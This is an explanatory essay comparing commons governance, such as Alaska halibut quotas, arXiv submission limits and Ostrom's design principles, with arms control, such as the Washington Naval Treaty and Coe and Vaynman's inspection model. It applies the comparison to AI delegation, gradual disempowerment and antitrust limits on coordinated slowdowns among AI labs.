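Managers have set scientific limits on the total halibut catch since the early 20th century, according to Kotlarov's *Development and Evolution of the Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fisheries* (2018). But any crew could take as much of the total as it could land before the season closed. As more boats with better gear joined, managers had to close the season sooner. The season lasted about 125 days in 1975, about 25 in 1980 and two or three by the late 1980s. This kind of fishing is called a derby.

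Suppose 1,000 boats each land a tonne a day, and the season closes once they have landed 10,000 tonnes. The season lasts ten days, and each boat gets 10 tonnes. Because the limit fixes the total catch, the crews are competing for shares of it. If one crew doubles its daily catch, it lands almost 20 tonnes and the others lose very little. If every crew doubles its daily catch, the season lasts five days, each crew still lands 10 tonnes, and all of them have paid for equipment that gained them nothing.

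By the mid-1980s, about 3,500 boats were fishing for halibut, including open skiffs, because a crew needed little more than lines and hooks. In the derby's final years, they landed the whole commercial limit of about 43 million pounds in a few days, according to *United States Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fixed Gear Individual Fishing Quota Program*, a summary by EDF, an environmental group that supports individual quotas. Crews went out in bad weather and lost or abandoned lines that kept killing halibut. Most of the catch had to be frozen. In 1983, the US government rejected a freeze on new boats, partly because the existing boats would have kept racing.

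In 1995 managers began giving each qualifying owner a lasting share of the catch. A holder's quota for the year is

(holder's shares / all shares) × total catch limit.

The quota formula has the same form as the contest formula, (x/X) × V, but x is a crew's shares rather than a rival's spending. Fishing faster doesn't increase those shares, so a crew with 0.1% of the shares can land its 10 tonnes in March or in October.

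In the table, the fleet size comes from *Design Features of a Catch Share Plan for Commercial Halibut and Sablefish*, the later season dates come from NOAA Fisheries' *Season Dates for Fishing under the Individual Fishing Quota (IFQ) Program* (2024), and the rest comes from Kotlarov.

| Alaskan halibut | Before quotas, or as they began | Under quotas |
|---|---|---|
| Season | 2 to 3 days | Mid-March to mid-November in most years |
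| Catch compared with the limit | Up to 7.6% over in some areas | 6% under on average |
| Halibut killed by lost gear each year | 1.82 million pounds | 180,000 pounds |
| Boats | 2,057 | 1,090 by 2010 |

Kotlarov gives a shorter average season of 145 days, but even that is about 50 times as long as the derby. Deaths at sea fell too, and shops could sell fresh halibut for most of the year. However, the prospect of quotas had set off another race. Crews expected to receive free shares based on their past catches, so some kept fishing at a loss to build a record.

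Ending the race didn't secure the stock either. During the derby's last years, survey lines caught more halibut than in earlier decades. By 2018, after more than 20 years of quotas, the total weight of halibut was near its historic low. The fish had been growing more slowly, for reasons biologists don't fully understand. An average 20-year-old female measured 168 cm in 1985 and 123 cm in 2014. The quotas may not have caused this, but they only divide up the catch, and someone still has to decide how large it should be.

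Alaskan halibut was an extreme case. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, paired each of 39 American fisheries that had adopted individual quotas or similar rights with a similar fishery that had not, and compared the two before and after the change. Anything that lengthened the season in both, such as better weather, would not count as an effect of the quotas. On average, crews took about a month longer to land their fish, according to KPBS's *The Race To Fish Slows Down* (2017).

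Some seasons became shorter. In New England, the haddock season shrank while the cod season lengthened, as Birkenbach reports in *More Value From the Same Fish* (2018). Crews that catch several species may spread out their catch of the valuable one and catch the cheaper ones earlier. But the average result supports a warning in *Slowing the race to fish*, the researchers' commentary on their study, that limiting only the total catch "can even make racing worse".

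### Two papers a month

arXiv is a website where researchers post papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them. Volunteer moderators turn away poor ones, and an hour they spend on one paper is not available for another. Their time is the shared resource. Publication credit is the positional prize, because a long list of papers helps a candidate for a university job mainly if the other candidates' lists are shorter.

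Writing a paper used to take long enough to keep the work of arXiv's moderators manageable, but AI tools have made it much quicker. In response, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month from 1 October 2026. Boboris (2026) announced the limit on the site's blog, in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, and calls it a stopgap. The October figure comes from Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

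| Month | Submissions to arXiv |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026, the first month of the limit | 42,152 |

Submissions rose by 4.4% in October. They had grown by almost 3% a month on average over the previous two years, so there is no sign that the limit reduced the total. But one month of data isn't enough to tell how many papers would have arrived without the limit.

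The limit could also help moderators without reducing the total number of submissions. Gault (2026), a reporter for 404 Media, quotes Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, who blames a relatively small share of authors for taking up far too much of the moderators' time and delaying other people's papers by days or weeks. If the limit stopped those authors while many others each sent in a single good paper, moderators might have less work even as submissions rose. Waiting times would be a better measure of whether the limit helped moderators than the number of papers.

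Submissions in arXiv's AI category rose more than sixfold in two years while other categories roughly doubled, according to 闻乐 (2026), a writer for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. These figures do not show that rivalry caused the surge, because AI makes papers easier to write even for researchers with no competitors. Some of the difference between categories may also reflect the growth of AI research.

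The halibut managers limited the total catch and let each crew take what it could. arXiv instead limits each person to two papers a month and sets no limit on the total, so 25,000 people could submit 50,000 papers a month. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large teams to take turns submitting. Five co-authors could submit ten papers a month between them.

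The rule makes authors bear some of the burden they place on others. A rejected paper counts towards the limit of two, because moderators have already spent time on it. An author who splits one study into three thin papers now has to wait a month to submit the third.

Protecting one group of moderators may shift the work to another group. SocArXiv, a similar site for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI for about three months starting in November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), writes that the pause was meant to relieve moderators and encourage authors to distribute their work in other ways.

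### What delegation might use up

Some argue that delegating to AI threatens consumer demand, the supply of human expertise, reliable public information, and people's bargaining power with firms and states.

| | Is there a stock? | Does it renew? | Who draws on it? | Does a race drive this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer demand | No, it is a flow of spending | Yes, once displaced workers earn again | Firms that lay off workers | Partly, if AI also raises output |
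| Human expertise | Yes, experienced workers | Slowly, as beginners learn | Firms that hire experienced people but train too few | Probably in part |
| Reliable public information | Partly, in checked work and readers' trust | Yes, if people keep checking | Anyone who publishes unchecked AI output | Where speed or volume brings rank |
| Human bargaining power | No, it depends on who needs whom | Not by being left alone | Firms and states that stop needing people | Partly, but other motives would remain |

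In the layoff model, consumer demand recovers as soon as workers are paid again, so there is no stock to deplete. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that letting new firms enter the industry wouldn't end the excess automation.

Expertise is more like a fish stock. Suppose a country has 1,000 experienced loan officers, 5% of them retire each year, and training takes five years. Banks have to take on 50 trainees a year to keep the number steady. If they cut this to 20, the number of experienced officers stays the same for five years, because earlier trainees are still finishing. It then falls to about 760 over the next ten years and eventually approaches 400. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns of this kind of delayed loss, in which firms save money now but reduce the future supply of experienced staff.

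Training may stop even if it would pay for itself in the long run. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) points out that beginners can't borrow against skills they don't yet have, because a lender can't repossess what someone has learned. Instead, they do routine work in exchange for training. If AI does that work more cheaply, they have less to offer.

An employer could still choose to pay for training. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), beginners would then have to learn on the hardest tasks, because AI has taken over the easier ones, and the firm would have to accept lower quality while they learned. But a bank that trains beginners may lose them, once they are trained, to a rival that trained nobody. Price competition makes this worse if paying for trainees forces the bank to charge borrowers more.

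It isn't yet clear that the supply of experienced workers is shrinking. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites studies from the United States and Sweden that found declining employment or hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI. Other research found no distinct fall in junior hiring after large language models arrived, and in some settings the apparent effect was much weaker once researchers accounted for remote work. One study of job advertisements found a relative decline in exposed occupations, but no clear difference between junior and senior posts.

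Reading public information doesn't use it up the way catching fish does, but the information can become less reliable. If 90 of 100 papers on a subject are sound and authors add 80 unsound ones, only half of the papers are then sound, even though all 90 good ones are still there. This is closer to what the fish farmers did when they fouled their lake than to overfishing.

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, uses a theoretical game model to study how people decide whether to check AI's work. Relying on AI can make sense for each person, but when everyone does it without safeguards, they end up in a prisoner's dilemma that lowers shared standards of evidence. Hila argues that a society could get stuck in this state. This can happen without a race, because someone with no rivals may also skip a tedious check. Rivalry adds another reason to skip it when people are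 rewarded for working quickly or producing more.

Bargaining power is the hardest to describe as a stock because an employer can reduce it just by having an AI system available, whereas a fish stock doesn't shrink just because someone owns a better net. Suppose a strike by a bank's loan officers costs the bank $1 million a day. If an AI system can handle 90% of their work, the strike costs only $100,000 a day. The officers lose most of their leverage even if the bank never switches the system on, because it could do so on the first day of a strike.

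The bank also gains from its officers' weaker position, whereas crews that overfish damage their own future catch. Leaving the officers alone for a few years wouldn't restore their leverage. They would regain it only if the bank needed them again. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents human agency as a level between 0 and 1, and distinguishes a low level, which might be temporary, from a permanent loss. The scale is only conceptual shorthand, so it doesn't measure how close people are to either.

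### Is gradual disempowerment a commons problem?

The case for calling human influence a shared resource is strongest for expertise. People need skill to run a bank or a ministry, or to take over when an AI system fails. Every organisation benefits if such people are available, and each can save money by leaving others to train them. The resulting shortage may not show for years, and it lasts long after firms start training people again. If human influence depends on this kind of skill, delegating work to AI could use up that influence even though nobody wants that to happen. But skill doesn't guarantee influence. A dictatorship can have excellent engineers and civil servants who have no say in how it is run.

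On the opposite view, people lose influence because institutions stop needing them, which requires neither rivals nor a shared stock. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this could happen. Institutions treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and hand more decisions to AI. People then lose the ability to make or challenge those decisions, which makes the change irreversible. A world government with no competitors could go through every step, since several of the motives that Kulveit and colleagues list don't depend on rivals. Even this process includes some depletion, because people need time to regain an ability they have lost through lack of practice.

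Another possibility is that firms and states are racing for position and depletion is a by-product. In the halibut derby, for example, lost lines killed fish that no crew landed. That loss fell by 90% once quotas gave crews time to recover their gear. If delegation is similar, rivals that agreed to slow down would also do less damage to expertise and public information. This view explains why a firm might keep delegating even when it can see the damage coming. However, the evidence that firms adopt AI because their rivals do is still only suggestive.

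The by-product view seems most plausible for expertise and some public information, but it leaves out much of the loss of bargaining power, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear most. If all banks agreed to wait a day before answering loan applications, some loan officers might keep their jobs, but they would have little leverage if the bank could quickly replace them. Banks might also use the extra day for a cheaper AI review and train nobody. To keep up the supply of experienced officers, they would need a rule about training as well as one about speed, just as the halibut fishery needed a catch limit as well as individual quotas.

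## Governing a commons and controlling an arms race compared

The rule banks would need about training resembles a catch limit, and the rule about speed resembles an arms treaty. Fishing communities and governments have long experience with both kinds of agreement, which tend to fail for different reasons.

### Ways of governing a commons

According to Ostrom's *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1999), the standard method of managing a fishery is for officials to set a total catch and divide it into quotas. Alaska's halibut managers eventually did this. If crews may sell their quotas, crews with low costs can buy more from the others without changing the total. Officials can also charge a fee for every tonne landed and raise it until the catch falls to a level the stock can sustain.

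Another method is to give users property rights. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2010) lists five: the right to enter, to harvest, to manage the resource, to keep others out, and to sell or lease any of these rights. Villagers who may not sell their forest can still limit their own cutting and turn strangers away, though many economists assumed that people who couldn't sell a resource didn't own it in any useful sense.

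Ostrom disagrees with the standard method mainly over who should be in charge. Many developing countries nationalised their land and water in the 1950s and 1960s. Local users' rules lost their legal force, and the governments had too few staff to enforce new ones, so in practice anyone could take what they liked. In a study of over 100 irrigation systems in Nepal, farmers' canals of mud, rock and sticks supported better harvests than modern concrete ones run by national agencies.

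Ostrom also tried to find out which rules made a commons last, but she failed because the rules varied too much from place to place. She and her colleagues counted 27 kinds of rule about who may use a resource and 112 about what users may take, when and where. The long-lasting cases shared more general features, which she called design principles. A later version of the list is roughly as follows.

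1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more also contribute more.
3. Most of the people affected can take part in changing the rules.
4. The people who monitor the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start low and rise for repeat offenders.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
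7. The government recognises the users' right to make rules.
8. If the resource belongs to a larger system, small groups govern it within larger ones.

Of more than 100 studies that assessed the principles, two-thirds found that systems that lasted mostly followed them and systems that failed didn't. That is a good record for such a general list. But people who already get along may find it easier both to adopt such rules and to conserve their fish, so the studies don't prove that the rules made the systems last.

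### Talk and fines in the laboratory

Experiments can separate the effect of a rule from the character of the people who adopt it. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) let some groups talk, let others fine one another, and let a third set do both.

Eight players each received 10 or 25 tokens a round. A token earned 5 cents in a safe market. In a shared market, each token earned

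23 − X/4 cents,

where X is the number of tokens that all eight players put in. The group does best with 36 tokens in the shared market, each earning 14 cents. But a player who thinks only of their own earnings will put in 8, so the total comes to 64 and each token earns 7 cents. With 10 tokens, a player then makes 66 cents a round instead of 91.

The table shows the share of the possible gain over the safe market that the groups achieved. The figures come from Ostrom's 1999 article, except the 90%, which comes from her 2010 article.

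| What the players could do | Tokens each | Share of the possible gain | Broken agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing but choose | 10 | 37% | |
| Nothing but choose | 25 | −3% | |
| Talk before every round | 10 | Close to 100% | 5% |
| Talk before every round | 25 | 62% | 13% |
| Fine each other without talking | 25 | 39%, but fees and fines cancelled the improvement | |
| Talk once, then fine each other | 25 | 85%, or 69% after fees and fines | |
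| Agree on a limit and on their own fines | 25 | 93%, or 90% after fines | 4% |
| Decline to agree on fines | 25 | 56% | 42% |

Talk worked very well, even though players saw only the group's total and never learned who had cheated. Standard game theory predicts that talk will change nothing, since nobody has to keep a promise. Players scolded the unknown culprit, in one case as "some scumbucket", and the culprit often stopped cheating. Talk was less effective when players had 25 tokens, when cheating could do more damage. If the others keep to the best total, a player with 25 tokens can cut everyone's return by more than a third, compared with only a tenth for a player with 10.

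Fines alone worked less well than letting players talk. Players had to pay to fine someone, yet they fined each other far too often, sometimes apparently in revenge against people they suspected of having fined them. Groups that chose their own penalties did best. However, only six groups had that choice, and the four that took it may have been more cooperative to begin with.

A rule imposed from outside can limit overuse less effectively than conversation among users. In five Colombian villages, forest users playing a similar game could talk to each other. In five others, players faced a limit set at the ideal level, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round. The players under the limit took more than those who could talk.

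A charge of 7.9 cents for each token put in the shared market would also bring the total down to 36, because self-interested players would then put in 4.5 each. But a player with 10 tokens would earn 55 cents a round, less than the 66 cents from overuse, unless the organisers gave the money back. Fishing crews therefore have good reason to prefer free quotas to a charge, even when both would save the same number of fish.

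No player in these experiments could use a temporary lead to eliminate the others. Hostile states often fear that a rival will do this, so promises and scolding are unlikely to be enough for them.

### Agreements between enemies

The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin set out the modern theory of arms control in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). In their account, the aims of arms control are to make war less likely, less destructive if it comes, and less costly to prepare for. Enemies can share these aims because both sides may lose from a war or an arms race.

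None of the aims requires fewer weapons. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from the same year, accepts that an agreement might not reduce the level of armament. If each state has ten missiles in the open, whichever fires first may destroy the other's, so each has a reason to fire first. If each has twenty that can survive an attack, neither gains much by firing first. Both states are then safer with twice as many missiles, whereas doubling the catch limit in a fishery would rarely make the fish safer.

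States also want different things from the same treaty. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage, and argues that governments have usually pursued several of these at once. A state seeking advantage will try to limit the weapons its rival builds best, just as a fishing crew with large past catches will want quotas based on them.

Under mutual restraint, each rival limits an activity on condition that the others do too. Rivals need verification, a way to check that the others are keeping the agreement. They also need protection against breakout, in which one rival leaves the agreement or breaks its limits fast enough to gain a lead before the others can respond.

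Very low limits can make breakout more dangerous. If two states may have 1,000 missiles each, a state that hides 20 more has a lead of 2%. If the limit is 20, hiding 20 more gives it twice as many as its rival, and if the limit is zero, only the cheating state has missiles. So rivals may need better verification to eliminate their weapons than to keep a large number on each side.

### When inspection is itself a threat

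If arms races waste money and inspectors can catch cheats, arms treaties should be much more common than they are. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2% of its output. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states hold back because inspections may also reveal how to attack them. They say the fear of cheating can't explain the shortage of treaties by itself, because a state can always prove its honesty by letting inspectors go wherever they like.

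An agreement therefore has to meet two conditions. Inspection must be thorough enough to deter cheating, but it mustn't reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather use the information than keep the deal. In a simplified form that ignores the lower value of future gains, Coe and Vaynman's condition for deterring a secret weapons programme is

(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that the programme succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects it if it hasn't yet succeeded. S is what the cheat would lose if the deal collapsed, G is what it would gain from the weapons, and k is the cost of the programme.

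If S = 20, G = 100 and k = 1, inspectors need at least a 39% chance of detecting a programme that has a 10% chance of success in each period. If the chance of success is 20%, they need about 94%. Suppose that any inspection with more than an 80% chance of detection would reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile. Inspections with a 39% to 80% chance of detection would then be acceptable for the slower programme, but no inspection would be acceptable for the faster one, even though both states would be better off with a deal.

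Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also handled Saddam Hussein's personal security, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed its own people in earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance to inspections as a sign that he had something to hide, which helped bring about the 2003 invasion.

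Better inspection methods can sometimes verify compliance without exposing secrets. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union inspect each other's missile sites anywhere and at any time. American officials then realised that they couldn't accept this, because Soviet inspectors would see their most secret factories. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles instead used a sensor at the exit of a missile factory, which showed whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

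Coe and Vaynman assume that a state will respond once it has caught a cheat. The American defence think tank NIPP (2026) doubts this, arguing that the United States tends to overlook violations to keep an agreement alive and goes on complying long after the other side has stopped. If so, detection alone won't deter cheating, because S is a loss only if the victim ends the deal. But governments would still need evidence of a violation before they could choose whether to act on it.

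Earlier researchers considered domestic politics the main obstacle to arms control, whereas Coe and Vaynman think it causes trouble mostly because safe inspections rarely satisfy the sceptics. But according to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), changes of leadership or social unrest sometimes make an agreement possible.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

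After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships. According to the U.S. Navy, President Woodrow Wilson had proposed more than 50 new front-line ships, enough to overtake the British navy. On 6 February 1922, the three countries signed a treaty with France and Italy in Washington that limited the fleets of all five. The limits in the table come from the treaty's text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), part of the US government's series *Foreign Relations of the United States*. Capital ships are battleships and battlecruisers.

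| | Capital ships, tons | Compared with the US | Aircraft carriers, tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |

The negotiators at the Washington Naval Conference cared about the ratio between the fleets. With limits half as large, Japan's fleet would still have been 60% as big as America's. No scientist could have calculated that America's limit of 525,000 tons of battleships was a safe amount. Japan accepted a lower limit partly because the treaty also restrained the Americans. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that a smaller American fleet would be less of a threat in the Pacific.

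The treaty also restricted other ways of gaining an advantage, since tonnage alone didn't decide who was stronger. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Owners of merchant ships could not prepare them in peacetime for conversion into warships, except by strengthening the decks for small guns.

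The signatories scrapped ships and gave up their existing building programmes. With a few exceptions, they also promised to start no new capital ships for ten years, according to the text published by HistoryCentral. The 1930 *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, reproduced by NavWeaps, extended the pause to the end of 1936. However, the United States might have built fewer ships even without a treaty, because American voters had already turned against Wilson's programme in 1920.

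The treaty needed no inspectors because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British navy was confident it would soon hear of any new one. Aircraft were much harder to limit because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Armies could expand quickly by calling up trained civilians. France wanted inspections of both aircraft and armies, but Coe and Vaynman found that Britain refused because inspectors would have discovered how few supplies its forces had. France might then have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

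The rivalry moved to smaller ships. The treaty didn't limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*. It only limited each ship to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and navies built cruisers up to that size. The London treaty of 1930 set totals for these ships too, but only for the United States, Britain and Japan.

Any signatory could end the Washington treaty after 1936 by giving two years' notice, and Japan did so in December 1934. The preamble of the next treaty, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, lists only the United States, France and Britain. Coe and Vaynman attribute the collapse to political change in Germany and Japan, not to secret cheating. Verifying whether a rival is keeping an agreement can't make the rival want to stay in it. The notice period was still useful because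 it gave the other signatories two years to prepare, and a battleship took longer than that to build.

The treaty saved money on battleships for more than a decade, but many people consider it a failure because it prevented neither an arms race nor another world war.

### The differences side by side

| | Governing a commons | Controlling an arms race |
|---|---|---|
| What the agreement limits | Total use | The gap between rivals |
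| What one party achieves by holding back alone | More is left for everyone, unless others take it | It falls behind |
| What the parties must measure | The stock and what each user takes | What each rival has and how fast it could add more |
| Who must join | Users who account for most of the total | Every rival strong enough to upset the balance |
| What an outsider does | Takes what members leave (leakage) | Gains a lead, as in a breakout |
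| Whether parties can trade permits | Usually | Not with or between rivals |

Restraint by one party has some value in a fishery. When the two boats from the earlier example were each taking 6 tonnes from a stock of 50, either could have saved the stock by cutting its own catch to 4 tonnes. It would have earned less than its neighbour, but both would have kept their fishing ground. In an arms race, a state that cuts its army alone does not protect anything it shares with its rival.

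Members of a commons can also offset an outsider's use by reducing their own. If a fishing ground can sustain a catch of 10,000 tonnes and foreign boats take 1,000, the members can limit themselves to 9,000. This is unfair to them, but the fish survive. The five naval powers couldn't have offset an outsider's battleships by scrapping more of their own. Instead, they agreed not to build an outsider any warship larger than they allowed themselves, which limited what it could buy.

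The clearest difference is in permit trading. Suppose two boats each have a quota of 5 tonnes and sell their fish for $1,000 a tonne. One spends $600 to catch a tonne and the other $200, so their combined profit is $6,000. If the boat with lower costs buys the other's quota, their combined profit rises to $8,000. The total catch is still 10 tonnes, so the trade does no extra harm to the fish stock.

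If two states each have permits for 100 missiles and one buys 50 permits from the other, the total is still 200, but one state can have 150 missiles and the other only 50. A state is unlikely to sell superiority to its enemy, but a third country might. If France had sold its whole capital ship allowance to Japan, Japan's allowance would have risen from 60% of America's to 93%. The United States would have been less safe and would have had no say in the sale. The Washington treaty ruled out the most direct form of such a deal by forbidding members to sell or give warships to any foreign navy.

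### Applying the comparison to delegation

The stock of experienced loan officers needs to be governed as a commons. If the country needs 50 trainees a year, the rule has to set that total, and it hardly matters which banks do the training. One bank that trains ten extra beginners helps even if no other bank does the same. The government can count loan officers and trainees and record the officers' ages. Not every bank has to join, as long as those that do can train enough people, although banks that stay out will try to hire officers they haven't trained. A bank that is bad at teaching could pay a better one to train its share.

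Ostrom's principles for governing a commons only partly fit this case. Banks know who the other banks are and could monitor one another's training of loan officers. But Ostrom studied people who depended on the resource they shared, and a bank that expects never to need loan officers again has no interest in preserving the supply.

Competition over the speed of lending calls instead for a minimum wait that applies to every bank competing for the same borrowers, whether the wait is one day or three. A bank that waited alone would lose customers and save nothing for the others. If one large lender were exempt, it could take so many borrowers that the other banks would stop waiting. Lenders in another country could be exempt as long as they didn't compete for the same loans.

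Tradable permits for instant decisions might still work among banks, though not among armies. Suppose each bank had permits to approve 1,000 loans a day instantly and could sell any it didn't use. A large bank might buy most of them and win more borrowers, but it would have to pay the other banks, and that money could make up for their lost business. Two hostile air forces couldn't sensibly trade permits for AI systems that choose targets without human approval, because money can't easily make up for the loss of a country's independence.

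Those air forces would also struggle to measure what they had agreed to limit. An aircraft that needs a person to approve its targets may look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software change could turn one into the other within minutes. The air forces would not get the warning that battleships gave in the 1920s. In Coe and Vaynman's model, λ would be high, so inspections would have to be very thorough, and inspectors who read the software might learn how to defeat it.

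Civilian uses make this harder. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that states want to limit costly military competition without losing valuable civilian technology. Coe and Vaynman mention an extreme solution for the armies of the 1920s, a ban on all motor vehicles. This would have been much easier to check than a ban on military vehicles alone, but it would also have deprived everyone of lorries and tractors. A limit on all large AI systems would similarly be easier to check than a limit on military ones, but much of the harm would fall on hospitals and banks.

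### Norms and taxes

In *Social norms as positional arms control agreements* (1998), Frank argued that social disapproval can slow an arms race without a formal agreement. Students mock classmates who study too hard, neighbours frown on showy spending, and news organisations have had unspoken agreements not to dwell on lurid stories. Random drug tests for athletes are a formal rule with the same purpose.

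However, a norm can also discourage useful behavior. A norm against extra study, for example, can limit what students learn as well as their competition for rank. Norms also weaken over time, and Frank thought that economic forces had already broken down many of them by the 1990s.

Doctors might look down on a hospital that let an AI system make diagnoses unsupervised, and the prospect of their disapproval could hold other hospitals back for a while. Disapproval would work only if doctors could see what other hospitals did and cared about their colleagues' opinion. A new company that employed hardly any doctors would have little to fear from it. Firms could turn the norm into a written agreement, but that might break antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors.

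A tax can restrain people who don't care what others think. Costanza (1984), in *The Nuclear Arms Race and the Theory of Social Traps*, shows this with the dollar auction, in which the two highest bidders both pay but only the highest gets the dollar. If you have bid 95 cents and your rival bids a dollar, stopping costs you 95 cents, while winning with a bid of $1.05 costs you a net 5 cents. Bidding again therefore makes sense if you think your rival is more than 10% likely to give up. With a tax of 86% on each bid, the new bid would cost you $1.95, and you would lose slightly more by winning than by stopping. Costanza tried such a tax in classrooms and found it very effective at ending the bidding.

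The auctioneer could tax both bidders, as a government could tax instant loan approvals at every bank in its country. Costanza acknowledges that states have no such authority above them, but suggests that countries without nuclear weapons could form a cartel and refuse to trade with nuclear powers that didn't pay a weapons tax. Citizens can also put pressure on their own state, as the peace movements of the 1980s did by making nuclear weapons a greater political liability in western Europe and the United States. But this pressure works like a tax that only one bidder pays, which may persuade that bidder that the prize is worth more.

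## Restraint among competing firms

Competing firms, unlike hostile states, are subject to a government that could tax or limit them all, though it usually forbids them to agree on limits among themselves.

### Why mutual restraint looks like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the good they do for competition against the harm. A few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, which means courts rule against the firms whatever their reasons were.

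Felstead (2026) writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that an agreement to pause AI development could count as a limit on output, because rivals would be agreeing not to develop or release products. Banks that agreed to wait a day before answering loan applications could face a similar charge.

The rule of reason might not save such an agreement either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, so the engineers couldn't defend the ban by arguing that competition was bad for safety.

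Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the companies. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and damages of three times the loss. If a court found that a slowdown had cost 10 million subscribers $2 a month each for a year, the loss would be $240 million and the companies would owe $720 million.

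Rivals who restrain each other need commitments, a way to check them and consequences for cheating. Felstead points out that the same features would prove an illegal agreement. He compares several versions of a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the plan, a company stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other companies then stop work on similar models.

| Who decides on the pause | Antitrust risk |
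|---|---|
| Each company, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| An auditor with a separate contract with each company | Higher, because one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| The companies, under an agreement with each other | Highest |
| A law that applies to all of them | Very low, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |

Other kinds of cooperation are less risky than a joint pause. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists sharing reports of accidents, testing each other's models and pooling computing power for safety research. In an article for Lawfare, he suggests the antitrust agencies could promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law allows companies to do more joint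 safety work than many people assume.

Courts have good reason to be suspicious of agreements to end a positional race, because they raise rivals' profits, as cartels do. When the two contestants for a prize of 100 each cut their spending from 25 to 12.5, each gained 12.5. Nobody else lost anything if that spending was pure waste, but if it had been improving a product, customers lost the improvement. A court would have to work out how much of the competition was positional, and per se rules exist partly to spare courts such inquiries.

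### The cigarette advertising ban

Cigarette companies faced the same legal problem in 1969. They offered to stop advertising on television and radio if Congress would protect them from antitrust law. Congress instead banned the advertisements starting in January 1971.

According to the Federal Trade Commission, the industry's spending on advertising and promotion fell about 30%, from $361 million in 1970 to $252 million in 1971. Profits at the large companies rose, and Americans bought slightly more cigarettes than the year before. This is roughly what one would expect if the advertisements had mainly moved smokers between brands. The evidence is confounded, however, because stations that carried cigarette advertisements had also been required to broadcast warnings against smoking, and most of those warnings disappeared too.

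No company had to trust its rivals, because anyone watching television could spot a violation. But the law covered only broadcasting, and companies moved money into other kinds of promotion, much as navies built more cruisers when a treaty limited battleships. By 1975, the industry was spending $491 million a year on promotion, about the same as in 1970 after adjusting for inflation.

The ban probably also helped established brands, because new brands could no longer advertise to smokers on television. Smokers gained little from the companies' savings. A limit can therefore end wasteful competition without benefiting the public.

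### The slowdown debate of 2026

In June 2026, Felstead reported that Anthropic, the maker of the AI system Claude, had said it expected to slow or pause its development of the most advanced AI if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Anthropic said that pausing alone would change which company was in front but would not start the public deliberation it wanted.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. It says competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped companies would start designing arrangements for slowing down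 before the government got involved.

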